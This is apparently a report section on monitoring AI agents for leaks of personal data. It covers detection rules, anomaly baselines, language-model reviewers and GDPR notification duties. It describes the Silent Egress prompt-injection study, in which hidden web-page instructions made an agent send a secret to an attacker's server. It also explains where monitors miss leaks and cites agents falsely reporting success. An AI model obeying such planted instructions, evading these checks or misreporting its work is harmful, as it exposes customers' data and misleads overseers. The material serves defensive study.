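Requiring two signals at once can sharply lower the false-alarm rate. Suppose two checks each have 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. Both would flag only one in 10,000 harmless requests. The company would get about one false alarm and 4.5 real alerts a day, so 82% of its alerts would be real.

Different signals' errors are rarely independent. For example, two customers who share an account could set off both a check for lookups that return two people and a check for summaries that mention two people. Combining signals helps most when they come from different kinds of evidence, such as the agent's log and the network traffic.

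A sequence rule adds an order and a time limit. For the support agent, "read a customer record, then contacted a new destination" could work like this:

1. When the billing lookup returns a record, the monitor marks that run of the agent.
2. It compares each later connection from the run with the destinations the agent contacted in the past month.
3. If a destination is new, the monitor raises one alert with both events attached.

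Linking events into a single alert works only if the monitor can match each network connection to the agent run that made it. The time limit for linking events also matters, because one that is too long joins unrelated events and one that is too short misses delayed uploads.

Small details of a sequence rule can decide what it catches. Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* detects when an AI tool starts a program to compress or encode data and an outbound connection follows within 30 seconds. Both events must come from the same process, so a script that compresses a file and uploads it would match. But agents often use separate command-line programs for the two steps, which the rule would miss. Elastic (2026) also combines signals in a simpler way, giving critical priority to certain other security alerts if an AI tool is the process involved or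 its direct parent.

In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe a sequence that Datadog uses on its own agents. It links a prompt that looks like an attempt to extract data with a tool result that contains sensitive data in the same session. They limited it to credentials and selected kinds of personal data because email addresses often appear in routine work. To prove that data left the company, an investigator needs another event in addition to a match, such as a request that carried the data to an unauthorised destination. Because the sequence starts with a suspicious prompt, it would miss ticket 58213, where the customer asked an ordinary question.

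Checks on single requests miss data spread over several requests. A monitor can address this by keeping a running total for each session. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much each of an agent's replies reveals about a stored credential and adds up the estimates. As the total approaches a set limit, the system issues a warning, removes text or blocks the reply. The estimates come from a trained model and can be too low, so a total under the limit does not prove that the credential is safe.

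For the support agent, the company only needs to count the different customers whose details the agent has sent out while working on one ticket. The count should be one, but it reached two on ticket 58213. The company can compute it from fingerprints that include customer numbers, although it will not cover details that the agent has paraphrased.

A session total starts again with each ticket, so patterns that develop over weeks are harder to find. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested language models as reviewers on two sets of 54 scenarios. One reviewer judged each session separately, and another received the messages from all sessions in one long text. For both, recall was about half as high on the set where the signs of an attack were harder to recognise within a single session. The long text was well within the model's length limit, so the second reviewer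 had all the evidence for the attacks it missed. A third reviewer received only the 50 fragments that a program ranked as most important, and it had the best recall on both sets. Azarafrooz used one family of models and did not refine the prompts, so the loss of recall may differ with other models or prompts.

### Why an agent's normal behaviour is hard to define

Anomaly detection raises an alert when behaviour departs from a baseline (a record or model of normal behaviour). It can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. It does not explain them, and the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats diagnosis as a separate task.

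An agent's behaviour varies even when nothing is wrong. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent can take different steps each time it handles the same ticket. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes measuring this variation by running a system repeatedly on the same task with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory.

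A company can establish a baseline in a test, but conditions change once the agent is in use. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) points out that agents often gain new skills and add to their memory files, so an earlier assessment of an agent can stop being valid. The model provider may also replace the model. If the company never updates the baseline, ordinary changes cause false alarms, but if the baseline updates automatically, bad behaviour such as the repeated PixelLeak uploads can become part of what counts as normal.

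The baseline also depends on the people who use the agent. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested monitors on customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, with a language model playing the customer. The monitors were looking for runs that failed without an error message, not data leaks. They were measured by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. A monitor that compared each conversation's text with earlier successful ones scored 0.805, but only 0.547 when a different model played the customer. Run length didn't indicate failure consistently either, since failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones at the airline but slightly shorter at the shop.

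Their best single signal came from inside the agent's model. At each step t, they recorded hₜ, a list of d numbers that describes the model's internal state, and measured its distance from the average state in successful runs:

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each number over the successful runs, and the double bars denote the magnitude of the resulting vector. The score for a run is its largest zₜ. This score reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting the steps. The company with the support agent could not use it because the company has no access to the internal state of the model, which an outside provider runs.

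Naagarajan and Streif set their alert threshold so that 10% of successful runs would exceed it, which would mean about 200 false alarms a day for the support agent. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for review. Levine and colleagues similarly treat anomalies as leads to investigate, and would not raise a security alert for a jump in an agent's costs unless it came with a policy violation or a risky action.

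A bad transfer that looks ordinary will still rank near the bottom. In the test of *LogNEO*, 71% of 50 missed anomalies were abnormal values inside ordinary events. The detector could not find these because it modelled only the order of event types. Four of the methods in *ANT* caught nearly every session in which an agent attacked a website but none in which it wrote malicious code, because that traffic resembled normal programming. Ticket 58213 would rank low for the same reason.

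### Review by a language model

A language model can read a whole session and judge whether the agent's actions fit the request. Without special training, such models can raise far too many alarms. *AgentForesight* (2026) tested several on agent runs in which nothing had gone wrong. GPT-4.1 raised a false alarm in 86% of them and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 43%. A much smaller model trained for the task did so in 2.4%. Naagarajan and Streif tried a Mistral model as a reviewer, and it called 99% of runs failures. Both tests were about detecting failed tasks rather than data transfers, and today's leading models may do better. But even at a rate of 2.4%, the support agent's 2,000 tickets a day would produce almost 50 false alarms for its reviewers.

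A program simpler than a language model can be the better choice for ranking. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared reviewers on runs where an agent might have reported success without achieving it. Each reviewer flagged the 10% of runs it considered most suspicious. A small text classifier found 72% of the false reports, and the best language-model reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were correct, but the figures imply that about 7% of all runs contained false reports. If the classifier had the same error rates on 10,000 requests a day, five of them bad, it would raise about 540 alerts a day, and under 1% would be real.

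The most useful evidence from live agents comes from Uber, where the system described in *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had been running for more than ten months on over 7,200 computers. Every hour, a small program on each computer reads the histories that coding tools store locally and reconstructs the sessions, from the user's prompt to the tool calls. The system processes more than 10,000 sessions a day in two stages. One language model quickly dismisses sessions that are clearly harmless. A second model examines the rest and can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policies.

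Uber's analysts labelled 34% of the resulting alerts as real problems and 49% as false alarms. The other 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly tests by Uber's security staff. Many false alarms came from complex sessions, such as work on a large codebase.

The share of real alerts is much higher than in the support agent's example, partly because the most common problem was less rare. The system found hundreds of credentials accidentally shared outside the company. Li and colleagues do not report the total number of alerts, but they write that there were soon more credential alerts than analysts could review by hand. The labels also do not show how many leaks the system missed, because analysts labelled only the sessions that raised an alert.

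Uber then added a check that scans prompts for credentials before the coding tool sends them. It uses patterns and randomness tests instead of a language model. It flagged 212 credentials in hundreds of thousands of sessions, and 206 were real, a precision of 97%. The check would not detect a payment history that belongs to the wrong customer.

Li and colleagues also tested the two-stage system on 302 prepared tasks, 42 of them malicious. It caught 28 of the 42 and flagged none of the 260 harmless tasks, while three competing systems each flagged between 30 and 40 harmless ones. But that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.1%, or about 115 false alarms a day on 10,000 sessions. The system caught only one of five attacks in which an agent exceeded its proper access to data, the category closest to the support agent's mistake. It cost an average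 of 2.4 cents per task, so reviewing all 2,000 tickets would cost the company about $48 a day.

Unlike fixed rules, language-model reviewers can be manipulated by instructions in the sessions they read. Azarafrooz warns that messages that are harmless in separate sessions can combine into a prompt injection against a reviewer that reads them together.

### Comparing defences: Silent Egress

A monitor can block a suspicious request instead of reporting it. In *Silent Egress*, an eBay study published in February 2026, Lan, Kaul and colleagues compared several ways to stop an agent from sending data out. Their test agent ran on one small open model, qwen2.5:7b, with a secret placed directly in its conversation. They asked it to summarise web pages that contained hidden instructions to send the secret to a server they controlled.

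In 423 of 480 runs (88.1%), the agent sent at least one request to that server. In 95% of the successful attacks, its final answer to the user was harmless, so a company that checked only the agent's answers would have missed nearly all of them. This is the study's strongest result because it comes from requests that the server received. The 88.1% rate is less informative because Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy, with minimal instructions to the agent. A larger model might resist more often or follow the hidden instructions more reliably.

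They then tested each defence in 30 runs of one version of the attack.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 57% | 57% |
| Allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
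| Keyword filter | 23% | 0% |
| Randomness filter | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that network controls are much more reliable than instructions to the model. This is plausible because a network block works whatever the model does, but the test was easy for these controls. The attacker's server had the address evil-collector.net, and the allowlist contained only three company addresses and example.com. The filter for suspicious addresses blocked any path containing the word "collect", which appears in the path of the paper's own example attack. The results don't show how the allowlist or the filter would handle data sent to a stranger's account on a service the company uses every day.

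The results for the content filters are harder to explain. A filter examines a request after the agent has tried to send it, so it should not affect how often the agent tries. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23% with the keyword filter and to zero with the randomness filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when the randomness filter is active, but they describe no mechanism that would inform the model of the filter. The randomness filter would also have let through the example key printed in the paper, SECRET_API_KEY_12345, because the key's entropy is only about 3.85 bits per character and the filter's threshold was 4.0. The key was easier for the keyword filter to catch because it contains words from that filter's list.

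Some of the paper's Leak@k figures also contradict the metric's definition. Leak@k is the share of runs in which sensitive data appears in at least one of the first k requests, so it cannot fall as k increases. For one group of runs, the paper gives a Leak@1 of 0.263 and a Leak@3 of 0.158. At least one of these figures must be wrong, or the team calculated them differently from how the paper describes.

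The study also reports no false positives in 120 runs with harmless pages. Lan and colleagues counted a false positive only if the agent contacted the attacker's server, and a harmless page gave it no reason to do so. The result supports their claim that the hidden instructions caused the requests, but it doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the filters would have blocked or how many false alarms a real monitor would raise. Before a proposed rule goes live, the company can estimate the false alarms for its own agent by running the rule on a past week of traffic, about 70,000 requests, and having someone check a sample of the alerts.

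## What the law requires, and the personal data in monitoring records

Once a reviewer confirms that an alert is a real leak, the company may have only three days to report it to a regulator. If the support agent's customers are in the EU, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to an agent as to any other software that handles personal data.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and one that handles the data on a controller's behalf is a processor. The company is the controller of its customers' data. The ticketing service and the model provider are normally its processors, provided they use the data only on the company's instructions. Processors are not third parties under the GDPR, even though they are outside companies.

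### Duties before a leak

Article 30 of the GDPR requires most controllers to keep a record of their processing, which is an inventory rather than a log of individual actions. The support agent's entry would list its purpose, the kinds of customers and data involved, the recipients, any transfers outside the EU, the planned deletion times and the security measures. If the harness sends telemetry to its maker, the entry should list the maker as a recipient. Monitoring the agent also uses personal data, so it needs an entry too.

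Article 28 requires a contract with each processor, in which the processor must agree, among other things, to help the controller with security and breach notification. If an agent runs on its provider's servers, the contract is also the company's best chance to get access to the provider's records.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures that suit the risk. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, covers breach detection in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). The guidelines treat the ability to detect and report a breach promptly as an essential part of security, and give tools that analyse data flows and logs as an example of how to detect one. A controller therefore needs some means of noticing leaks, but the GDPR doesn't prescribe an inspecting proxy or any particular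 log format.

### Who must be told about a breach

A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, among other harms. It can be accidental, and the EDPB includes incidents that arise from an organisation's own processing, so a breach does not require an attacker.

Not every mistake by the support agent is a breach. When it looked up two customers, it sent both records to the model provider. If the contract allows the provider to process billing records, sending the extra record violates the GDPR's rule against using more data than necessary, but the company could argue that no unauthorised recipient obtained it. The summary on ticket 58213 is a clearer case of a breach if somebody with no right to customer 2087's details can read it.

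The company must document every breach, including its causes, its effects and the company's response. It must also notify the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the company must also tell them. The level of risk depends on the kind of data, how easily someone could identify the people in it, how severe the consequences could be and who received the data.

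A controller may not need to notify anyone if the data went to a "trusted" recipient. The EDPB gives the example of data sent by mistake to the wrong department or to a regular supplier. If the controller knows the recipient well enough to expect it to delete the data and not misuse it, the breach may be unlikely to put the people concerned at risk. The controller must still document the breach.

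By contrast, the guidelines treat damage as likely when a breach reveals health data. The table applies these tests to three versions of the mistake on ticket 58213. In the second and third versions, a setting in the ticketing service also emails each comment to the ticket holder.

| Who received what | Notify the authority? | Tell customer 2087? |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff and the ticketing service received the full summary; both are trustworthy and the service confirms deletion | Probably not | Probably not |
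| Customer 1041 received the phone number and last payment | Probably | Only if a high risk is likely |
| Customer 1041 also received the remark about debts and an operation | Yes | Probably |

The second version resembles an EDPB example in which a bank's customer receives somebody else's monthly statement. The bank has to notify the authority, but tells the affected person only if the risk is high. The two customers on ticket 58213 share a surname, so they may be related or know each other, which could make the remark about the operation more harmful.

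### When the 72 hours begin

Article 33 requires the controller to notify the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. According to the EDPB, a controller is aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate a suspicion for a short time, and it does not count as aware during that period.

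An alert doesn't necessarily start the 72-hour notification period, but the controller can't delay the deadline by leaving the alert unread. It has to act on initial alerts, and an authority can treat a late response to a real breach as a failure to notify. A monitor that produces 100 false alarms a day can therefore create a legal problem as well as an expense, because a real alert may wait in the queue for days.

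The following timeline uses the third version of the mistake, with invented times.

| Time | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March, 10:42 | The agent posts the summary, and the service emails it to customer 1041 | The breach occurs, but the 72 hours have not begun |
| Monday, 22:00 | The monitor finds two customers' details on one ticket | The company has a suspicion to investigate |
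| Tuesday, 09:00 | A reviewer opens the alert | The short investigation begins |
| Tuesday, 11:30 | The reviewer matches the phone number to customer 2087 and confirms that the email went out | The company is aware |
| Tuesday afternoon | Staff delete the comment, ask customer 1041 to delete the email and assess the risk | The company must contain the breach and decide whom to tell |
| Friday 13 March, 12:00 | The 72 hours end | The authority should have the notification by now |

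The deadline is noon because the EU's general rules on time limits do not count the hour in which the period begins. Weekends count towards the 72 hours. The company must also tell customer 2087 without undue delay, though the law sets no fixed number of hours for this. It should contact her directly, explain the likely consequences in plain language and describe what it has done.

The start of the period can depend on who informs the company. If customer 1041 had sent the company a copy of the email on Monday afternoon, the company would have been aware on receiving it, because the copy was clear evidence. The same applies when an outside researcher sends a company working links to its customers' records. If the ticketing service noticed the mistake first, it would have to tell the company without undue delay, without first assessing the risk. In principle, the company would become aware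 when the service told it.

The notification must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the company's response, with approximate numbers of people and records where possible. Without a log of the records the agent read and sent, the company may struggle to give these numbers. It can still notify the authority on time and add details later. The company faces no penalty for reporting an incident that proves not to be a breach. If the same fault put many customers' details on the wrong tickets within a short time, the company may be able to report all of these breaches in one notification.

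Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that kept no useful records may never become "aware" of a breach, but the authority can penalise inadequate security separately, and missing records can be evidence of poor security.

These deadlines may change. The European Commission has proposed extending the 72 hours to 96 and requiring notification of the authority only when a high risk is likely, according to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*. The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor supported both changes in February 2026, according to the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that in October the member states' governments adopted a negotiating position that also includes the 96-hour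 deadline. The governments also want each country to have a single entry point for incident reports, but talks could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

In the support agent example, the higher threshold would matter more than the extra day. The company would no longer have to notify the authority of the second version of the mistake unless the company found a high risk. The authority would have fewer minor reports to read, but it would also get fewer early signs that an agent was repeatedly mixing up customers.

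### An example from the United States

The United States has no general federal law on breach notification, so companies must follow state laws. California's law, section 1798.82 of its Civil Code, requires a business to notify residents if an unauthorised person has acquired, or probably acquired, certain unencrypted data about them. This duty depends on the type of data rather than the risk the breach creates. The main category combines a first name or initial and a surname with an item such as a Social Security number, a payment card number with its security code, or medical information. Since January 2026, businesses have had to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, with exceptions for police investigations and for work needed to establish the breach's scope.

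The summary on ticket 58213 would probably fall outside this law, because phone numbers are not on the list and the remark about the operation appears with a surname but no first name or initial. Under the GDPR, the same remark would count as health data about an identifiable person. A company that serves both places therefore cannot rely on a single detector for listed identifiers to decide whom to notify.

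### Logging under the EU AI Act

The GDPR requires controllers to be able to account for their use of personal data, but it doesn't require a log of every action by an agent. The EU AI Act comes closer for high-risk systems, which Article 12 requires to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system's operation and follow its performance after sale. For most of these systems, the article doesn't list the fields to record. As Zhao points out, it also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

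The Act divides responsibilities between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Articles 19 and 26 require both to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A company that builds an agent for its own use and puts it into service under its own name can be both provider and deployer.

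A system is high-risk because of its purpose, not because it acts autonomously. Annex III lists uses such as selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets essential public services. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. An agent that decides which customers can have credit would probably fall under Annex III. One that summarises billing questions would normally fall outside both annexes, even though it might leak more personal data.

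The logging duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. Zhao gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. According to the recitals to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight had made compliance harder than expected.

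The postponement does not change what the GDPR requires for the support agent. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that EU data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the Act. A company must therefore protect the personal data in a log even when the Act requires it to keep that log.

### What to keep in monitoring records

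The log entries that could prove the mistake on ticket 58213 contain the ticket, two billing records and the summary. If the company keeps this text for every ticket, it will hold text from 60,000 tickets after 30 days and about 360,000 after six months. Someone who stole the log could learn far more from it than the support agent has ever leaked.

The GDPR limits personal data to what its purpose requires (data minimisation) and does not allow a company to keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary (storage limitation). A company can follow these rules by keeping different details for different lengths of time, but each detail it removes may prevent an investigator from answering a question later.

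The simplest measure is to leave out data that nobody needs. Login tokens, for example, are more useful to an attacker than to an investigator, who only needs to know which account the harness used. If three entries contain the same conversation, the company can store it once and refer to it from the other two.

Redaction removes personal data from text before storage. A program can replace each phone number with a placeholder, using the same placeholder whenever the number recurs. An investigator can then trace a number from the billing lookup to the summary without seeing the number itself. A separate, protected table can link the placeholder to the customer. Such a log is still personal data, because someone with the table can identify the people in it.

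But redaction removes only what the detector finds. In the summary on ticket 58213, it would probably remove the name and phone number but might leave "the customer who missed three payments after her operation". The log would then still contain the most sensitive detail, without the identifier that was easiest to investigate.

Hashing replaces data with a cryptographic fingerprint. If the company stores a keyed hash of each phone number the agent sends, an investigator can later confirm that the agent sent customer 2087's number, but the hash cannot show what an unknown message contained. If the company keeps only a hash of the whole summary, the investigator needs the exact text to confirm that the agent sent it.

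Recording a hash instead of keeping a copy works well for files the organisation already holds. In Zhao's fictional firm, a person's approval of an attachment includes its hash, and the mail gateway computes the hash of the attachment it delivers. If the two match, the agent sent the approved file, and the gateway does not have to keep a copy. But the support agent writes new text for every ticket, so the company may have no other copy to compare with the hash.

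The next table shows what an investigator could learn about the post on ticket 58213 after the company had deleted everything except the item in the first column.

| What the company kept | Did the phone number leave? | What else did the summary contain? | What a thief could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Yes | All of it | All of it |
| Text with placeholders, and the table that links them to customers | Yes, if the detector found it | Everything the detector did not remove | The remark about the operation; the phone number too, if the thief has the table |
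| Keyed hash of each detected item | Yes, if the detector found it | Unknown | No text; with the key, guesses at phone numbers |
| Hash of the whole summary | Only if somebody has the exact text | Unknown | No text |
| Time, tool and recipient | Unknown | Unknown | That the agent posted a comment |

Encryption avoids this loss of information because an authorised person can recover the full text. The company can store the key separately and require two people to approve its use. If somebody steals only the encrypted log, the company may not have to notify the authority. The EDPB accepts this if the encryption is strong and the key is safe, and it takes a similar view of data protected by a secure keyed hash. If the key later leaks, the company has to reassess the risk.

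Limiting access to the log helps prevent misuse inside the company. A reviewer who handles routine alerts may need only the flagged sentence and a note that it concerns a different customer. If the alert seems real, an investigator can request the full entry, and the system records who opened it and why. Under the GDPR, customers may ask for a copy of their data or for its deletion, so the company has to be able to find that data in the log.

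One possible schedule for the support agent would keep encrypted full text for 30 days and event records with keyed hashes for six months. If a reviewer confirmed an alert, the system would copy the relevant entries into a case file before the 30 days ended. These periods are illustrative, since the GDPR sets no number of days. Under the GDPR, the controller also decides how long to keep breach documentation, and must be able to show the authority that it complied.

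Under this schedule, the company would be less certain about leaks it discovered late. After two months, it could confirm that a known phone number had left but could no longer read the sentence about the operation. Keeping the full text for six months would solve this, but the company would then hold six times as much of it. For a log covered by the AI Act's six-month minimum, the company would first have to check that the shorter record still met the purposes in Article 12.

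Deleting logs early can also harm the people that data minimisation protects. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that people should be able to trace an agent's important actions to a person and contest them. An employee whose agent uploaded a customer list may need the full log to show that they asked for something else. This is a good reason to preserve the relevant records when a dispute begins, but a weak one for keeping every conversation indefinitely.

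### Limits on monitoring staff

The support agent's log contains little about employees beyond the names of the people who approve actions or open entries. A coding agent's log is much more revealing, because it can show when a developer works, what they don't understand, how often their code fails and any personal questions they ask the agent. The EDPB notes that even a log of who changed or deleted data can be personal data about the person who did so.

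The GDPR requires employers to have a legal basis for this monitoring. They can seldom rely on consent, because employees may not feel free to refuse. They more often rely on their legitimate interest in security, which they must weigh against the employees' interests. They must also explain the monitoring to staff, and systematic monitoring often requires a formal risk assessment beforehand.

The European Court of Human Rights set out more detailed tests in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). An employer had read an engineer's messages to his brother and fiancée on an account meant for customers, then dismissed him. The court found that the Romanian courts had not adequately protected his private life. It said they should have examined whether he knew about the monitoring in advance, how far it went, what justified it and whether the employer could have used a less intrusive method. It also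 held that a ban on personal use did not remove all his privacy at work.

These tests favour monitoring the agent over monitoring the whole laptop. The company can limit the inspecting proxy to the agent's programs, base alerts on the content of outgoing data and hide the employee's name until a reviewer confirms a problem. It should also tell staff that the agent's conversations are not private. Using the log later to compare developers' productivity would be a different purpose, which the company would have to justify separately.

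Some leaks are hard to find within these limits. Most of the PixelLeak images, for example, were in public repositories under employees' own usernames. An employer that systematically searches its employees' personal accounts is processing their personal data, even if the repositories are public. Searching for company screenshots or project names is easier to justify than collecting everything an employee has published.

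National law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The AI Act lets EU countries keep or adopt rules that protect workers better, as Osborne Clarke's text shows. The monitoring tool can be high-risk under Annex III if it uses AI to evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A tool that looks only for leaked customer data has a different purpose, but adding a score for each employee could change its classification.

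### Auditing calls without reading them: SealCall

A company may want an outside specialist to check its agent, because a specialist can learn from attacks on many customers. But to judge a tool call, the specialist normally needs the user's task, the call's contents and what the agent read earlier, and sending these would be another transfer of personal data. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents SealCall, a system that lets an outside specialist score a call without being able to read it.

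SealCall uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It checks each call before the harness runs it:

1. A trusted program under the company's control collects the task, the proposed call and the relevant parts of the agent's history.
2. It converts them into a list of 128 or 256 numbers that represent their meaning, the tool, the arguments and where the information came from.
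3. It encrypts the list and sends it to the auditor.
4. The auditor compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe calls and returns encrypted similarity scores.
5. The company's program decrypts the scores. If the highest one reaches a set threshold, it blocks the call.

If z is the list for the proposed call and pⱼ is the list for unsafe example j, the score is

s = maxⱼ (z · pⱼ)

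The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The program allows a call only if it is identical to the one the auditor scored and nothing relevant has changed since. If the agent changes the recipient after the check, the call needs a new score.

The encrypted calculation took 0.176 seconds per call on an ordinary computer. The average was 0.663 seconds including turning text into numbers, but not network delays. The same scoring without encryption took about 19 microseconds once the list was ready, so encryption made that step roughly 9,000 times slower. The total is still tolerable for the support agent, since checking its 4,000 daily tool calls would take about 44 minutes of computing and exchange about 1.8 gigabytes with the auditor.

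Detection is the larger problem. Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 calls from public collections, of which 535 were unsafe. It reached an F1 score of 0.840 and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the safe calls. At that rate, it would block about 450 of the support agent's harmless calls every day. Another setting, meant to limit the false alarm rate to 10%, had a rate of 15.3% on the test calls.

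The encrypted and unencrypted calculations led to the same decision in all 760 comparisons, so encryption did not cause these errors. The choice of scoring method mattered more. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, achieved an F1 of 0.913 with 8.9% false alarms on the same input, and needed only 0.043 seconds of encrypted calculation in the timing test. SealCall's method has the advantage of identifying the unsafe example that most resembles the call, which a reviewer can inspect. But the simpler classifier looks like the better choice for a company that mainly wants accurate decisions.

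Neither method could reliably tell when a change in permission made the same call unsafe. Luo and colleagues wrote 80 sets of four cases in which the proposed call and history stayed the same, but the permitted recipient, the purpose or another condition changed. No method they tested, including SealCall, got all four cases right in any set. Judging ticket 58213 requires this kind of distinction, because the same phone number is acceptable on customer 2087's ticket but not on customer 1041's.

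The privacy guarantee covers the contents of the call, but not the timing of the company's requests for checks or the size of the encrypted messages. It also assumes that the auditor performs the agreed calculation, since a dishonest auditor could return a false score. Because SealCall scores calls before they run, it does not give the auditor a readable record for investigating a leak later, so the company would still have to keep that record itself.

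## What review after the event cannot do

Even with complete records, the company learns about the summary on ticket 58213 only after the ticketing service has received it. It can then limit the damage but not fully reverse it.

### Disclosure cannot be undone

Suppose a reviewer confirms the leak and deletes the comment. Support staff can no longer read it on the ticket, but the ticketing service may still have the text in a backup. If the service emailed the comment to customer 1041, that person may still have the email, as may anyone they forwarded it to. The model provider has two copies of a conversation that contains customer 2087's record. If the provider has trained a model on that conversation, deleting the copies does not change the model.

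Deleting a public repository takes the original offline, but people who have already copied it keep their copies. Glow advises organisations affected by PixelLeak to remove the images everywhere, ask anyone with a copy to delete it, and replace any password legible in the images. Asking for deletion only works if the organisation knows who has a copy and that person cooperates.

Replacing a leaked password works well because the old one is useless once the system stops accepting it, but other data is harder to replace.

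| Leaked item | Possible remedy | What the remedy cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Login token | The company revokes it within minutes | Anything somebody did with it before then |
| Card number | The bank issues a new card | Losses before the bank blocked the old one |
| Phone number | Customer 2087 gets a new number and tells everyone who needs it | Calls and messages she received before the change |
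| Missed payments and operation | None | The recipient's knowledge of her debts and health |

For the last item, a fast response helps only if nobody has read the message yet.

### Why discovery is late

Nian and colleagues propose measuring the time from a policy violation to the point at which an auditor determines that it was one. A company can divide this delay into four parts:

delay = time to record + time to alert + time to review + time to confirm

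On ticket 58213, the whole process took 24 hours and 48 minutes. The table assumes that the harness sends its log entries to the monitor at the start of each hour.

| Stage | What happens | Time taken | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The log entry reaches the monitor | 18 minutes | Send entries immediately |
| Alert | The monitor flags the summary | 11 hours | Scan all day instead of once a night |
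| Review | A person opens the alert | 11 hours | Have someone on call; reduce false alarms |
| Confirm | The reviewer establishes whose data left and who received it | 2.5 hours | Log which records the agent read |

The log entry and the alert spent 22 of these hours waiting, so the company could remove most of the delay without improving its detector. But if a leak doesn't trigger an alert, the delay lasts until somebody finds the leak another way.

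Published detection times for breaches in general are much longer than a day. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives a median of 14 days between intrusion and discovery for targeted attacks the firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. IBM's annual study with the Ponemon Institute covers 602 organisations that had incidents between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that they took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it.

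Part of the gap between 14 and 183 days comes from comparing a mean with a median. A few very long cases raise a mean but barely affect a median, and Mandiant found a median of 122 days for espionage alone. The two samples also contain different kinds of incident.

Neither figure measures accidental transfers by agents, which could take more or less time to discover. In Mandiant's cases, the organisation found the first evidence itself only 52% of the time. Outsiders notified it in 34% of cases and the attackers did so in 14%, often to demand a ransom. When an agent uploads a file to the wrong place by accident, there is no attacker to send a ransom demand. Outsiders found the PixelLeak images, and Glow began contacting organisations on 9 September, about nine weeks after agents at one software vendor started publishing screenshots. But a customer who receives a stranger's details may complain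 the same day.

Logs may also no longer exist by the time a leak is discovered. Mandiant considers the standard 90 days of storage too short, because intrusions using one stealthy program went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. With full text kept for 30 days and keyed hashes for six months, the support agent's company would probably have lost both by the time it found a leak after 183 days. Mandiant warns that an organisation that cannot prove how far a breach went may have to assume and disclose the worst case.

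### How often a mistake repeats in the meantime

Every run of the support agent uses the same instructions and the same billing tool, so a fault in either can affect thousands of tickets. The number of tickets affected before discovery is

N = tickets per day × share of tickets affected × days until discovery

The table uses 2,000 tickets a day and three possible error rates.

| Time until discovery | 5 tickets a day (0.25%) | 100 tickets a day (5%) | All 2,000 tickets |
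|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8 hours | 5 | 103 | 2,067 |
| 14 days | 70 | 1,400 | 28,000 |
| 183 days | 915 | 18,300 | 366,000 |

An employee who handled 40 tickets a day and made the same mistake on every one would affect 560 tickets in 14 days. Their colleagues probably wouldn't all make the same mistake.

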